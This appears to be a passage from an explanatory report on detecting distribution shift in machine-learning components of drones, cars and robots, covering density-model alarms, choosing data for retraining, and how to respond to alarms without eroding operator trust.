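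A density model alone is not enough to show that a system has left its approved conditions, because the training data may not match those conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the approved conditions, whereas a rare European sign is within them but may hardly appear in the training data. Both may trigger the same alarm, but the remedy for the first is to restrict where the car drives, and the remedy for the second is to add training data. A rule that checks the car's location could tell them apart.

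Training data can also include cases outside the conditions a system is intended for. Dario and colleagues found that only 64 percent of their 12,212 training images were within the intended landing conditions, and they removed the rest before training. If they had kept those images, a density model might have treated landings outside the intended conditions as ordinary.

#### Choosing data for retraining

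Alarms about harmless shifts can also help engineers decide which data to keep. Sinha and colleagues note that a small delivery drone can store only a fraction of what it records. A reliable system rarely fails, even though its learned parts may often make errors, so keeping data only from failures would not be enough. They suggest labelling the inputs the model is most uncertain about.

A false alarm does much less harm here than in flight, since it wastes only some storage and a few minutes of labelling, so engineers can set a low threshold. But they shouldn't select data by unusualness alone, because at the site with many narrow gaps, most images are familiar and the drone needs more practice with them. Data from failures and near misses would help provide that practice.

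Adding the new data to the training set may not be enough. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot trained to do well on average across ten tasks. Training might make the robot better at loading dishwashers but worse at sweeping, which would be a problem for a user who mostly wants the floor swept. Engineers can reduce this risk by grouping the data by task or conditions and checking performance in each group.

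Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers who retrain a model also update the detector and the safety case. If engineers retrain a drone's controller on images of blue walls but keep the old density model, the detector will keep raising alarms in every building with blue walls.

Hodge and colleagues warn that frequent alarms can also make operators distrust a detector. One way to avoid this is to respond differently to different alarms. A density-based alarm could make the drone save its images and notify an engineer, while only a predicted failure would make it land. The drone might still have to land after a density-based alarm if it was not approved to fly in the new conditions, or if a failure would be serious enough to justify many unnecessary landings.
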